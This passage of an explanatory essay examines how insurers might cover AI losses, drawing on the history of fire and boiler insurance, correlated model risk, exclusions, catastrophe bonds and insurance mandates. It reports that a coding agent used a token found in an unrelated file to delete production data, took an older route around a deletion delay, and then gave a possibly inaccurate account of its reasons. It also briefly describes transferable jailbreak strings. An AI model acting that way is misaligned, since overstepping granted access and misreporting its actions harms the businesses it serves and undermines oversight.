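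Kidnap insurers dealt with a similar problem by making every syndicate follow the same procedure. AI insurers could ask every developer they cover to check the identity of users who want access to the most dangerous abilities, and to warn other developers about banned accounts. These measures would not stop criminals who run a downloadable model on their own computers.

### An agent with a valid password

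Some losses involve neither a criminal nor an ordinary accident. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted data that PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental businesses, kept with the hosting company Railway. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete live data.

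When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test system. Language models can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused their behaviour, so an insurer should give more weight to the log of commands.

The loss turned out to be smaller than it first seemed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered it. Railway keeps its own disaster backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of the incident for the company, says the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. An insurer would mainly have faced a claim for interrupted business and the work of restoring the service.

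Nobody at PocketOS wanted the deletion, so it was accidental from the company's point of view. But many cyber policies pay only after a particular event, such as a break-in. The table shows how a typical policy would apply to the same deletion, though wordings vary.

| Who deletes the data | Accidental for the company? | Does a typical cyber policy pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal with a stolen password | Yes | Yes, as unauthorised access |
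| An angry junior employee | Yes | Usually |
| A careless employee | Yes | Only if it covers mistakes as well as break-ins |
| An agent with a valid password | Yes | Unclear |

Infosecurity Magazine calls the last case "the PocketOS problem" and warns that a policy becomes less likely to pay as a company gives its agents more freedom. Insuring an agent as a regular employee may not help. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that a commercial property firm tried this and had to buy a special policy instead.

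Insurers might also argue that harm from an AI agent isn't an accident because the company chose to deploy it, according to National Law Review. That argument shouldn't succeed often, because people also drive cars deliberately and their insurers still pay for crashes. But some courts don't consider a deliberate act an accident even when its result is unintended, so a company would be safer with policy wording that mentions AI agents.

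### How insurers were changing their wording in 2026

In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that most insurers were clarifying how their existing policy language applied to AI instead of adding exclusions. The article drew on interviews with eight executives and with analysts. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the companies reviewing their policies, and QBE said its cyber policies would still pay when an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident.

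That leaves the PocketOS problem unresolved, because a deletion with a valid token may not be a conventional cyber incident. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the head of Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of a password. Armilla sells specialist AI cover, so it benefits if customers worry about gaps in their cyber policies, but the table suggests he is right about this gap. Even a policy that clearly covers AI may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine describes a company with $5 million of cyber cover whose insurer would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

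Clearer wording would give insurers a reason to prevent these losses. In the PocketOS case, Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route without the delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route, and it also offers tokens that work for only one project. An insurer could require both precautions.

Such precautions may not stay effective as long as a sprinkler does, though. Abdelwahab says the agent bypassed protections that Railway had built for people using its website. The agent was not trying to cause harm, but when its first route was blocked, it looked for another, as a burglar would. An insurer would therefore have to keep testing whether agents had found a way around its requirements, as it does with criminals.

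Insurers have more reason to refuse cover when an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision. Reuters reports that some may classify this as a non-cyber event. Suppose a shop's agent orders 10,000 umbrellas. If the manager asked for 100 and the agent misread the number, the loss results from a mistake, and the broker Founder Shield already arranges cover for some errors of this kind. If the agent ordered them because it predicted a wet summer and the summer was dry, the loss results from a bad bet. If a policy covered such losses, the owner could have the agent gamble on the weather every year and keep the profits while the insurer paid for the losses.

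## Would AI losses be bounded and independent of one another?

An insurer can survive almost any single accident, but it may not survive thousands of customers having the same accident at once. If one shop's AI agent misreads a number and orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100, the shop's insurer can pay. But if the same insurer covers 5,000 shops whose agents are built on the same model, a faulty update could make them all misread numbers on the same morning. If each shop lost $50,000, the insurer would owe $250 million.

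### What a little correlation does

Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. The correlation between any two policies is r, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then

σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

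When r is 0, this is σ ÷ √n, so selling 10,000 policies cuts it to 0.01σ. When r is 0.05, 10,000 policies cut it only to about 0.22σ, which is 22 times as much and about the same as for 20 independent policies. Selling more policies hardly helps, because the result never falls below σ × √r.

For a $100,000 mill with a 1% yearly chance of burning down, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $9,950. An insurer of 10,000 independent mills expects to pay $1,000 per mill, give or take $100, and charges $1,300. If the correlation between mills' losses is 0.05, it should still expect to pay $1,000 per mill, but give or take about $2,200.

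The insurer might not notice such a correlation for centuries. Suppose 0.9% of the mills burn in an ordinary year, but once in 500 years half of them burn together. That produces a correlation of about 0.05. In an ordinary year the insurer collects $13 million and pays about $9 million, but in the bad year it owes $500 million.

### When whole cities burned

Fire insurers have also faced large losses that hit many policyholders at once. The Chicago fire of October 1871 left about a third of the city's people homeless and bankrupted more than sixty insurers. Policyholders recovered only about half of their insured losses. Local companies did especially badly because so many of their customers were in the burned district.

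In February 1904 a fire destroyed about 1,500 buildings in Baltimore. Fire crews came from other cities, but many of their hoses didn't fit Baltimore's hydrants. Most insurers paid, though several local companies failed. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, then sent engineers to inspect the water supplies, fire departments and buildings of large cities. In 1916 it published a schedule for grading cities, which insurers used in setting their rates.

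The board's report on San Francisco came out months before the earthquake and fire of April 1906. Zartman reprints an account by A. W. Whitney, a mathematics professor who studied the aftermath for the city's Chamber of Commerce. In three days the fire did more damage than all the country's large city fires of the previous forty years. Some insurers could pay only 30% to 60% of what they owed. Only three insurers were in receivership when Whitney wrote, because most policyholders settled for less instead of suing.

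Whitney also calculated how much of the fire risk came from city-wide fires, excluding San Francisco. For shop goods, this risk was half the risk from ordinary fires. For "fireproof" buildings, it was several times the risk from ordinary fires, presumably because such a building seldom caught fire unless its neighbours did. Similarly, if a business uses AI carefully, most of its remaining risk may come from the model it shares with others, because its precautions prevent its own mistakes.

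Whitney wanted insurers to spread their policies over many cities and to keep the amount they insured in any one district in proportion to their surplus (money held beyond what they expected to pay). Massachusetts had limited what an insurer could cover in parts of Boston but repealed the law. Whitney presumed the reason was that property owners couldn't get enough insurance.

Reinsurance spread the risk further by letting an insurer in one country pass part of a city's risk to companies in another. City fires had encouraged this business from the start. Cologne Re was founded after the Hamburg fire of 1842, and Swiss Re was founded after a fire destroyed much of the town of Glarus in 1861.

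### Is there any distance between AI systems?

A fire in Baltimore couldn't spread to San Francisco, but AI systems in both cities may depend on the same model. CSIS points out that a few base models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, are now built into hiring, lending, medical and legal software at thousands of unrelated companies. Many of these companies also rely on the same cloud services and the same tools for connecting a model to their data.

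Some shared failures would be sudden. A cloud service might fail for an afternoon, or someone might publish a trick that gets past the safeguards of every agent built on one model. Other shared failures would take years to appear. If a hiring model unfairly rejected older applicants at 1,000 employers, the claims would arrive gradually and might look unrelated. A court ruling can also connect losses. If a supreme court decided that chatbots were products, claims against many companies could become more expensive on the same day.

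CSIS overstates how much this separates AI from cyber risk when it argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that use the same software. NotPetya spread from company to company, and CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers even though it was available for little more than an hour. Insurers coped with CrowdStrike partly because many cyber policies cover business interruption only after a waiting period, often eight hours or more. That waiting period would also protect them from a short outage at an AI company, but not from agents that deleted files during it.

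AI can also make losses more correlated among companies that don't use it. The chief executive of the insurer Arch warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could make cyber losses faster, larger and more systemic, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Anthropic's Mythos a 'real, current threat' to the cyber market*. CSIS cites an estimate that the time from a flaw's announcement to its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Companies that install updates weekly were reasonably safe in 2018, but attackers can now reach all of them before any has the fix. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain.

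Whitney's rule that an insurer should never cover more in one city than its surplus shows how hard it is to spread this risk. An insurer with $500 million of surplus and a limit of $1 million per customer could insure 500 customers in each of twenty cities, or 10,000 in all. If it applied the same rule to each of four base models, it could insure only 2,000. The rule is probably too strict for models, because a single flaw wouldn't cost every customer of a model the full $1 million. But nobody knows whether a flaw would harm 1% of them or half.

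The insurer would also have to know which model each customer uses. Fire insurers had detailed maps of American cities, on which they could mark the buildings they covered and see when they had too many on one block. AI insurers mostly lack comparable records. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, described by CSIS, found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI and often couldn't tell whether they used it at all. Even good records would go out of date as customers changed models.

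Using different models makes losses more independent, but less so than it might appear. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built strings of text that defeated the safety training of a small open model. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers hadn't used to build them, but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models share some weaknesses but not all.

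Developers and deployers can limit the losses from a shared flaw in other ways. A developer can release an update to 1% of customers and wait a day before giving it to the rest, which CrowdStrike didn't do in 2024. This catches flaws that cause damage immediately, but not ones that take longer to show, such as bias in a hiring model. Deployers can restrict what each agent may delete or spend, so that a shared mistake does less harm at each company. A developer can also withdraw a bad model from all the customers it hosts the model for at once, as Waymo can ground its fleet, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

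Shared risk can, however, give an insurer more reason than its customers have to prevent losses. The Institute for Law & AI notes that making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains more from it than the owner does. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 10,000 deployers an average of $1,000 a year. No deployer would spend more than $1,000 a year to remove it, but an insurer covering all of them would spend up to $10 million. An insurer that followed Whitney's advice and covered only 500 would spend at most $500,000. Spreading the risk makes each insurer safer but gives it less reason to fix the shared cause. Fire insurers got around this by inspecting cities jointly, and AI insurers could jointly pay for tests of the most widely used models.

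### Thousands of claims at once

According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He said they couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

The number of claims matters less than their total. A thousand claims averaging $500,000 come to $500 million, the same as the single loss Kalinich thinks insurers can bear. Ten thousand claims averaging $3.25 million would come to $32.5 billion, what the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers. An insurer knows the most it can lose on one large policy, because the policy has a limit, but it may not know how many of its smaller policies cover businesses that use the same model.

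Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025. National Law Review lists the three main forms, all for general liability policies.

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
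| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and finished work |

State regulators have approved most requests to exclude AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that insurers had filed 4,078 such exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

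The exclusions are also a poor match for the danger Kalinich described. CG 40 47 applies to any injury or damage arising out of generative AI. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the contractor may have no cover, even though the accident is unrelated to any other customer's loss. Insurers could instead apply an exclusion or a lower limit only to events that hit many customers at once. Chubb has done something like this in cyber insurance since 2021, with separate limits for "widespread events".

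Brokers are resisting the broader exclusions. Marsh, the largest, told leading insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them, according to Hindustan Times. Its chief executive, John Doyle, predicted "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has a financial interest because it earns money by arranging cover, but a broker of its size can make insurers hesitate.

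Cyber insurers have done less to exclude AI. *When AI Goes Rogue*, an article published by the law firm Stewarts on 3 December 2026, says that cyber policies still rarely contain AI exclusions that affect victims of rogue agents. A typical policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. Some insurers now explicitly cover AI. CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June, and Cowbell will sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. This is good for customers, but it exposes insurers to an attack or failure that affects thousands of policyholders.

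Specialist insurers such as Munich Re protect themselves with low limits, of $50 million at most. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. This may inconvenience customers who want to upgrade, but it gives the insurer information it otherwise lacks about which models its policies cover. The insurer can then add up its limits for each model and stop selling when the total gets too high.

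### Large losses and unpayable ones

In its 26 October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Companies have good legal reasons to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is, but its claim about insurers' capacity is easier to check.

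Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had used without permission. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't cover the full amount, and Semafor reported in 2025 that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. Anthropic could afford it. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, so the settlement equals about 17 days' revenue. But it was more than insurers would bear. OpenAI reportedly had AI cover of up to $300 million in 2025, and George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

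| Loss | Who could pay |
|---|---|
| $50 million at one deployer | One specialist insurer, at today's highest limits |
| $500 million at one company | Several insurers sharing the cover |
| $1.5 billion at one developer | The developer, with some help from insurers |
| $30 billion across 10,000 businesses | Insurers together, though some might fail |
| Several trillion dollars | No company or insurer |

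American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, but that capital also backs every home, car and business policy they have sold. A loss of several trillion dollars would exhaust it. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance would hardly matter if AI did civilisation-scale harm.

Most AI losses will be far smaller. The insurance economist Martin Eling thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited costs, some liability claims, and cyberattacks that use AI. He thinks failures that affect many organisations at once are much harder to insure. For the cover insurers sell, he recommends narrow wording, low limits and prices based on imagined scenarios, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. That advice would keep insurers solvent but leave the largest losses with the developers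 and the people harmed, unless someone else agreed to pay.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money would be set aside from the start, the bond could pay everything it had promised, whereas some policyholders in San Francisco had to settle for 30% of what their insurers had promised.

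The yearly payment depends on how much investors expect to lose, plus extra for taking the risk:

payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives an annual payment of 10% to 14% of the money invested. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

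The arithmetic is correct, but the 2% is a guess. If the annual chance of a disaster that wiped out the bond were 0.2%, developers would be paying 50 to 70 times the expected loss. If it were 15%, investors would lose money on average even at the highest price. Investors can buy hurricane bonds because specialist firms simulate thousands of storms using a century of weather records. No comparable model exists for AI disasters. Cyber bonds are a closer precedent, but the first, which the insurer Beazley sold in 2023, covered only $45 million.

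Investors also need to know what counts as a disaster. A bond that paid after a court awarded damages could leave victims waiting for years. A bond that paid when an AI system did something measurable, such as gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, would pay sooner. But the system might do that harmlessly, or cause a disaster some other way. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a fixed total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

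AI Frontiers proposes dealing with that by charging each developer according to an independent index of its safety practices. The index might well help investors rank developers, as inspections help nuclear insurers rank plants, but investors couldn't tell from it whether the safest developer's yearly chance of disaster was 0.2% or 15%.

Hurricane bonds attract investors largely because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. AI bonds also lack this advantage. An AI disaster would probably bring down AI companies' share prices, so investors who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that AI was more dangerous than developers assumed. But a lack of buyers might equally mean that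 investors didn't trust the definition of a disaster. Even if investors bought all $500 million of the bonds, the money would cover less than 2% of a $30 billion loss.

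## Would insurers have leverage over the largest AI developers?

An insurer that can afford to cover a risk can reduce it only if the customer would rather accept the insurer's conditions than lose the policy. Hartford had this leverage over boiler owners. It insured so many boilers that it could refuse any one of them and lose little income, while an owner without insurance could lose much of what he had in an explosion.

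Lenders and laws often gave owners another reason to want cover. A bank that lends against a mill wants the mill insured because a fire would destroy the bank's collateral. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that have no insurance for spills and collisions. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. This shows how badly shipowners need cover, but the pressure came from governments rather than insurers.

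### Six and a half hours of revenue

The imaginary mill owner's $100,000 policy covered her only asset. The highest limit that specialist AI insurers offer, $50 million, is tiny for a frontier developer. In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion, or about $50 million every nine hours. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, it took in $50 million about every six and a half hours. The table uses that quarter's revenue and the $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September.

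| Amount | Time for Anthropic to take it in | Share of its cash and short-term investments |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the highest specialist limit | 6.5 hours | 0.04% |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported AI cover in 2025 | 39 hours | 0.2% |
| $1.5 billion, Anthropic's copyright settlement | 8 days | 1.1% |
| $20 billion, roughly the most cover any company can buy, by Trout's estimate | 108 days | 15% |

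OpenAI is in a similar position. It told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that rate it takes in $50 million in just under nine hours.

A developer's revenue overstates how much money it can spare. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion of that due within a year. But it raised more than $107 billion in November by selling shares in an offering and a private placement, so it could pay a $50 million claim without changing its plans.

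A company this rich gains little from a small policy. Suppose a developer expects $10 million a year in claims, and an insurer adds the same 30% as the mill insurer did, making the premium $13 million. The mill owner was willing to pay the extra because a fire would ruin her, but the developer can survive a bad year, so it would save an average of $3 million a year by paying the claims itself. It might still want the insurer's advice, but it wouldn't give up much to keep the policy. If the insurer asked Anthropic to postpone a new model for a week, and the delay cost 5% of a week's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $65 million, which is more than the policy could ever pay.

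Insurers would have more influence over smaller developers. In mid-2025, Trout put the annualised revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer, at about $100 million. A $50 million claim would have equalled six months of that revenue.

### What cover do the developers have?

The large developers buy ordinary business insurance, such as general liability and cyber policies, which Trout says are practically a prerequisite for selling to big companies. Less is known about their cover for AI itself. The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from unnamed people quoted in a Financial Times report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025). According to Insurance Journal, another person said the true figure was much lower, though all agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims.

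OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, or bearing its own losses, with or without a special reserve. It would have drawn on roughly $60 billion from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The reported $300 million of cover was 0.5% of that.

A federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2026, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much of that money is coming from Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, a court had found that training on the authors' books was lawful but that keeping more than 7 million pirated copies in a central library was not. An insurer with $1.5 billion at stake would have had good reason to ask where the books came from, and could have done so without understanding how the model worked.

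The developers may have so little cover because they can't buy more. Lewin-Smith of Testudo said that nobody sells cover in the billions, but that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy it, according to Hindustan Times. He sells AI insurance, so he has a reason to describe demand as strong. If he is right, insurers could gain leverage by offering much larger policies, though they would first have to be confident enough in their estimates to risk that much money.

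### Insuring yourself through a captive

A developer that can't buy enough cover can create a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored the idea.

Suppose a developer puts $1 billion into a captive, an insurer it owns, and a court then orders the developer to pay $400 million. The captive pays, but the group is $400 million poorer, just as if the developer had paid directly. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" for this reason.

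Money that a developer sets aside in a captive, an insurer it owns, is harder to spend on chips, so victims are more likely to get paid. A captive can also buy reinsurance, and the reinsurer may insist on its own inspection. But a captive's managers work for the developer whose decisions they would have to question. If a law or contract requires only that the developer have $1 billion of insurance, it can comply by using a captive, without any outsider judging the risk.

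Even when a licensed outside insurer issues a developer's policy, it may pass nearly all of the risk to the developer's captive, an insurer that the developer owns. Under this arrangement, called fronting, the outside insurer has little reason to examine the developer closely, as long as it trusts the captive to pay. Trout wants any compulsory insurance for developers to rule out pure captives.

### Losses larger than the company

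A developer has little reason to insure against debts larger than its assets, because its shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose a developer has $200 billion of assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Insurance for the other $800 billion would cost at least $800 million a year and benefit only the victims, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even if an insurer offered it. It also has no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on removing the danger, though that would prevent $1 billion a year of expected harm.

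This can matter for ordinary lawsuits too. If the authors' case against Anthropic had gone to trial, damages could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In 2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt several AI start-ups, though he noted that Anthropic might be able to raise the money. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay it. So the largest developers can probably afford the losses that insurers are able to cover, and no insurer will cover the losses that would bankrupt them. Insurers therefore have much less leverage over these developers than they had over mill owners, who needed insurance that insurers were willing to sell.

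Trout thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence are bigger problems than a developer's inability to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He hopes insurers could correct some of the competitive pressure and overconfidence, but overconfident people tend to buy less insurance. Trout says it is unclear whether this is true of companies, but if it is, the developers who most need an insurer's advice will be less likely than others to seek it.

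### Can a few large customers be easier to govern?

Having only a few customers can help an insurer. Trout points out that insurers make little effort to assess individual consumers, who are too numerous and varied, whereas manufacturers are fewer and keep better records. An insurer covering five frontier developers could assign a team of engineers to each. American Nuclear Insurers gives reactors this kind of attention.

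Reactor owners can't legally operate without financial protection, and they have only one pool to buy it from. If they could go without cover or buy it elsewhere, their small number would work in their favour. An insurer with five equal customers loses a fifth of its premiums whenever it refuses one, so its threats are less believable than Hartford's were. Nuclear insurance is good evidence that an insurer can afford to study a few large customers closely, but it doesn't show that those customers would put up with this if they were free to leave.

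### Would investors or lenders insist on cover?

Anthropic's November share sale was an early test of whether investors would insist on insurance. National Law Review reports that the company had warned them its existing insurance might be insufficient. Investors reportedly still ordered six times as many shares as were available, and Bloomberg Law observes that the insurance disclosures got far less attention than the demand for the shares. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

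The lack of cover didn't stop the sale, though investors might have paid even more for a well-insured company. The new shareholders can't easily insist on cover now, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. A fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies also has little reason to want each of them to buy insurance, since it has already spread its risk.

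Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell the major AI companies specialist policies meant to reassure investors and regulators. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and risked some money on its judgement. This gives the insurer a little influence, because the developer wants its approval. But a developer that fails the examination can try another insurer or not disclose that it applied.

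Directors may want insurance more than their companies do, because shareholders can sue them personally. Insurers could use that demand to press for safer decisions, but a 2006 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, which Trout cites, found that directors' insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate wrongdoing.

Lenders have a stronger reason than shareholders to demand that a developer buy insurance. A lender earns only interest however well the developer does, but it can lose its money if a lawsuit bankrupts the developer. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, so lenders already see some risk. There seems to be no public evidence that any lender has required AI liability cover as a condition of a loan. Lenders probably require fire insurance on the data centres they finance, which gives an insurer leverage over the cooling and wiring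 but not over the models running there.

### Pressure through business customers

Insurers could instead press deployers, who would then press developers. Insurers are already pressing deployers on a small scale. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI, and AIUC's certification can help vendors of AI agents get insurance. This is the best-supported channel in 2026, but there is little evidence that deployers pass the pressure on to the companies that train the models.

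Deployers seem mostly to be the weaker party in their contracts with AI developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. CSIS reports that large deployers have so few AI developers to choose from that they routinely accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier.

One important exception is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover their customers' losses from intellectual property claims. Developers will evidently accept some of their customers' risk to win business. But there is no evidence that insurers brought this about, and the promises don't cover injuries, cyberattacks or an agent's unauthorised actions.

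A single insurer would struggle to get more than cheap improvements from a large AI developer. Suppose it covers 5,000 deployers that each spend $20,000 a year on Anthropic's models, and it persuades all of them to switch to a safer rival. Anthropic would lose $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Insurers would need to move about 34,000 such customers to threaten even 1%, which they might manage together by writing the same requirement into their standard policies. A developer might add better logs or a confirmation step before deletions to keep one insurer's 5,000 customers, but the insurer couldn't expect it to delay a major model to keep them.

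### Could developers insure one another?

New England's factory owners formed a mutual instead of waiting for insurers to reward their precautions, and AI developers have far more money to do the same. If five of them each put in $10 billion, their mutual would have $50 billion, a thousand times the highest specialist limit. If one member then had a $20 billion claim and they shared it equally, each of the other four would pay $4 billion, so members would have a strong reason to care about one another's safety.

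Developers that formed a mutual would also have to let its inspectors see how they train and protect their models. A mill owner gave away few secrets by showing a rival his sprinklers, but an AI developer might reveal methods worth billions. The nuclear industry sends engineers from one company to inspect another's reactors, but American power companies mostly didn't compete for the same customers when this began. AI developers could hire independent inspectors who kept each member's secrets, much as METR does at Anthropic. Careful members would still have to agree to pay for losses caused by a rival's mistakes.

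For now a developers' mutual is conjecture. Trout would like to see one, but doesn't expect developers to form it unless the government intervenes.

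## Which proposals for AI liability and insurance does the history support?

The mildest proposal leaves insurance voluntary. A company selling an AI product would pass an audit against a published standard, buy a policy that pays if the product fails anyway, and show both to its customers. Trout expects demand for this because large businesses struggle to judge unproven AI products and want a sign that someone else has checked them. He has made this case with AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani. All three work for AIUC, so they gain if businesses start asking for these audits and policies.

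The early testing of electrical goods supports voluntary insurance for ordinary products, because the insurers who backed the testing had to pay when bad wiring burned a mill. But voluntary insurance can fail, as it did in the cyber market, where many insurers settled for questionnaires instead of testing. It also needs customers who can insist on a certificate. A hospital buying a scheduling agent from a start-up can do that, but few customers can insist on one from a frontier developer.

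### Making developers buy cover

Trout therefore wants the government to make frontier developers buy insurance, though only for disasters. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more. The policy couldn't exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or failures that spread through widely used agents. Developers couldn't use a captive, which is an insurer they own themselves, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

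No insurer sells such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail for limits much above $500 million. He wants the government to give developers a choice. They could form a mutual, which would return unspent premiums to them. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool that would charge more.

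At a premium of 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic took in about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The premium alone wouldn't change how Anthropic behaves, but the legal requirement to hold a policy would put pressure on developers.

Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that requires thousands of developers and deployers to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He predicts that insurers would then compete on price and learn about the risk only as claims came in, while the largest developers would use captive insurers. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose as more drivers bought insurance, which is another reason to doubt broad mandates.

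Nuclear power is the best precedent for the narrow version, because every reactor owner must carry insurance and buys it from one specialist pool. But a regulator can also shut reactors down, and after six decades the pool still offers only a quarter of the coverage limit Trout wants for AI.

Trout's two institutions would also make it harder to refuse insurance, which was Hartford's most effective tool. He notes that antitrust law wouldn't let a mutual exclude a developer arbitrarily, and a joint underwriting association exists to make sure everyone can get cover. He also doesn't want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development. A mandate would need to state when the insurer may refuse or suspend a developer on safety grounds, or the insurer could end up covering the developer it trusts least.

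A single insurer for the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards. In negligence cases, courts tend to compare the defendant with common practice in its industry. If the insurer paid for research that produced a better safeguard, every customer that hadn't adopted it would look negligent. Trout proposes strict liability for the disasters the policy covers, so that the developer pays whether or not it was careless.

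He points to workers' compensation. After American laws of the 1910s made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, insurers' engineers worked to make factories safer, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fall he cites began more than a decade after those laws and machinery was improving anyway.

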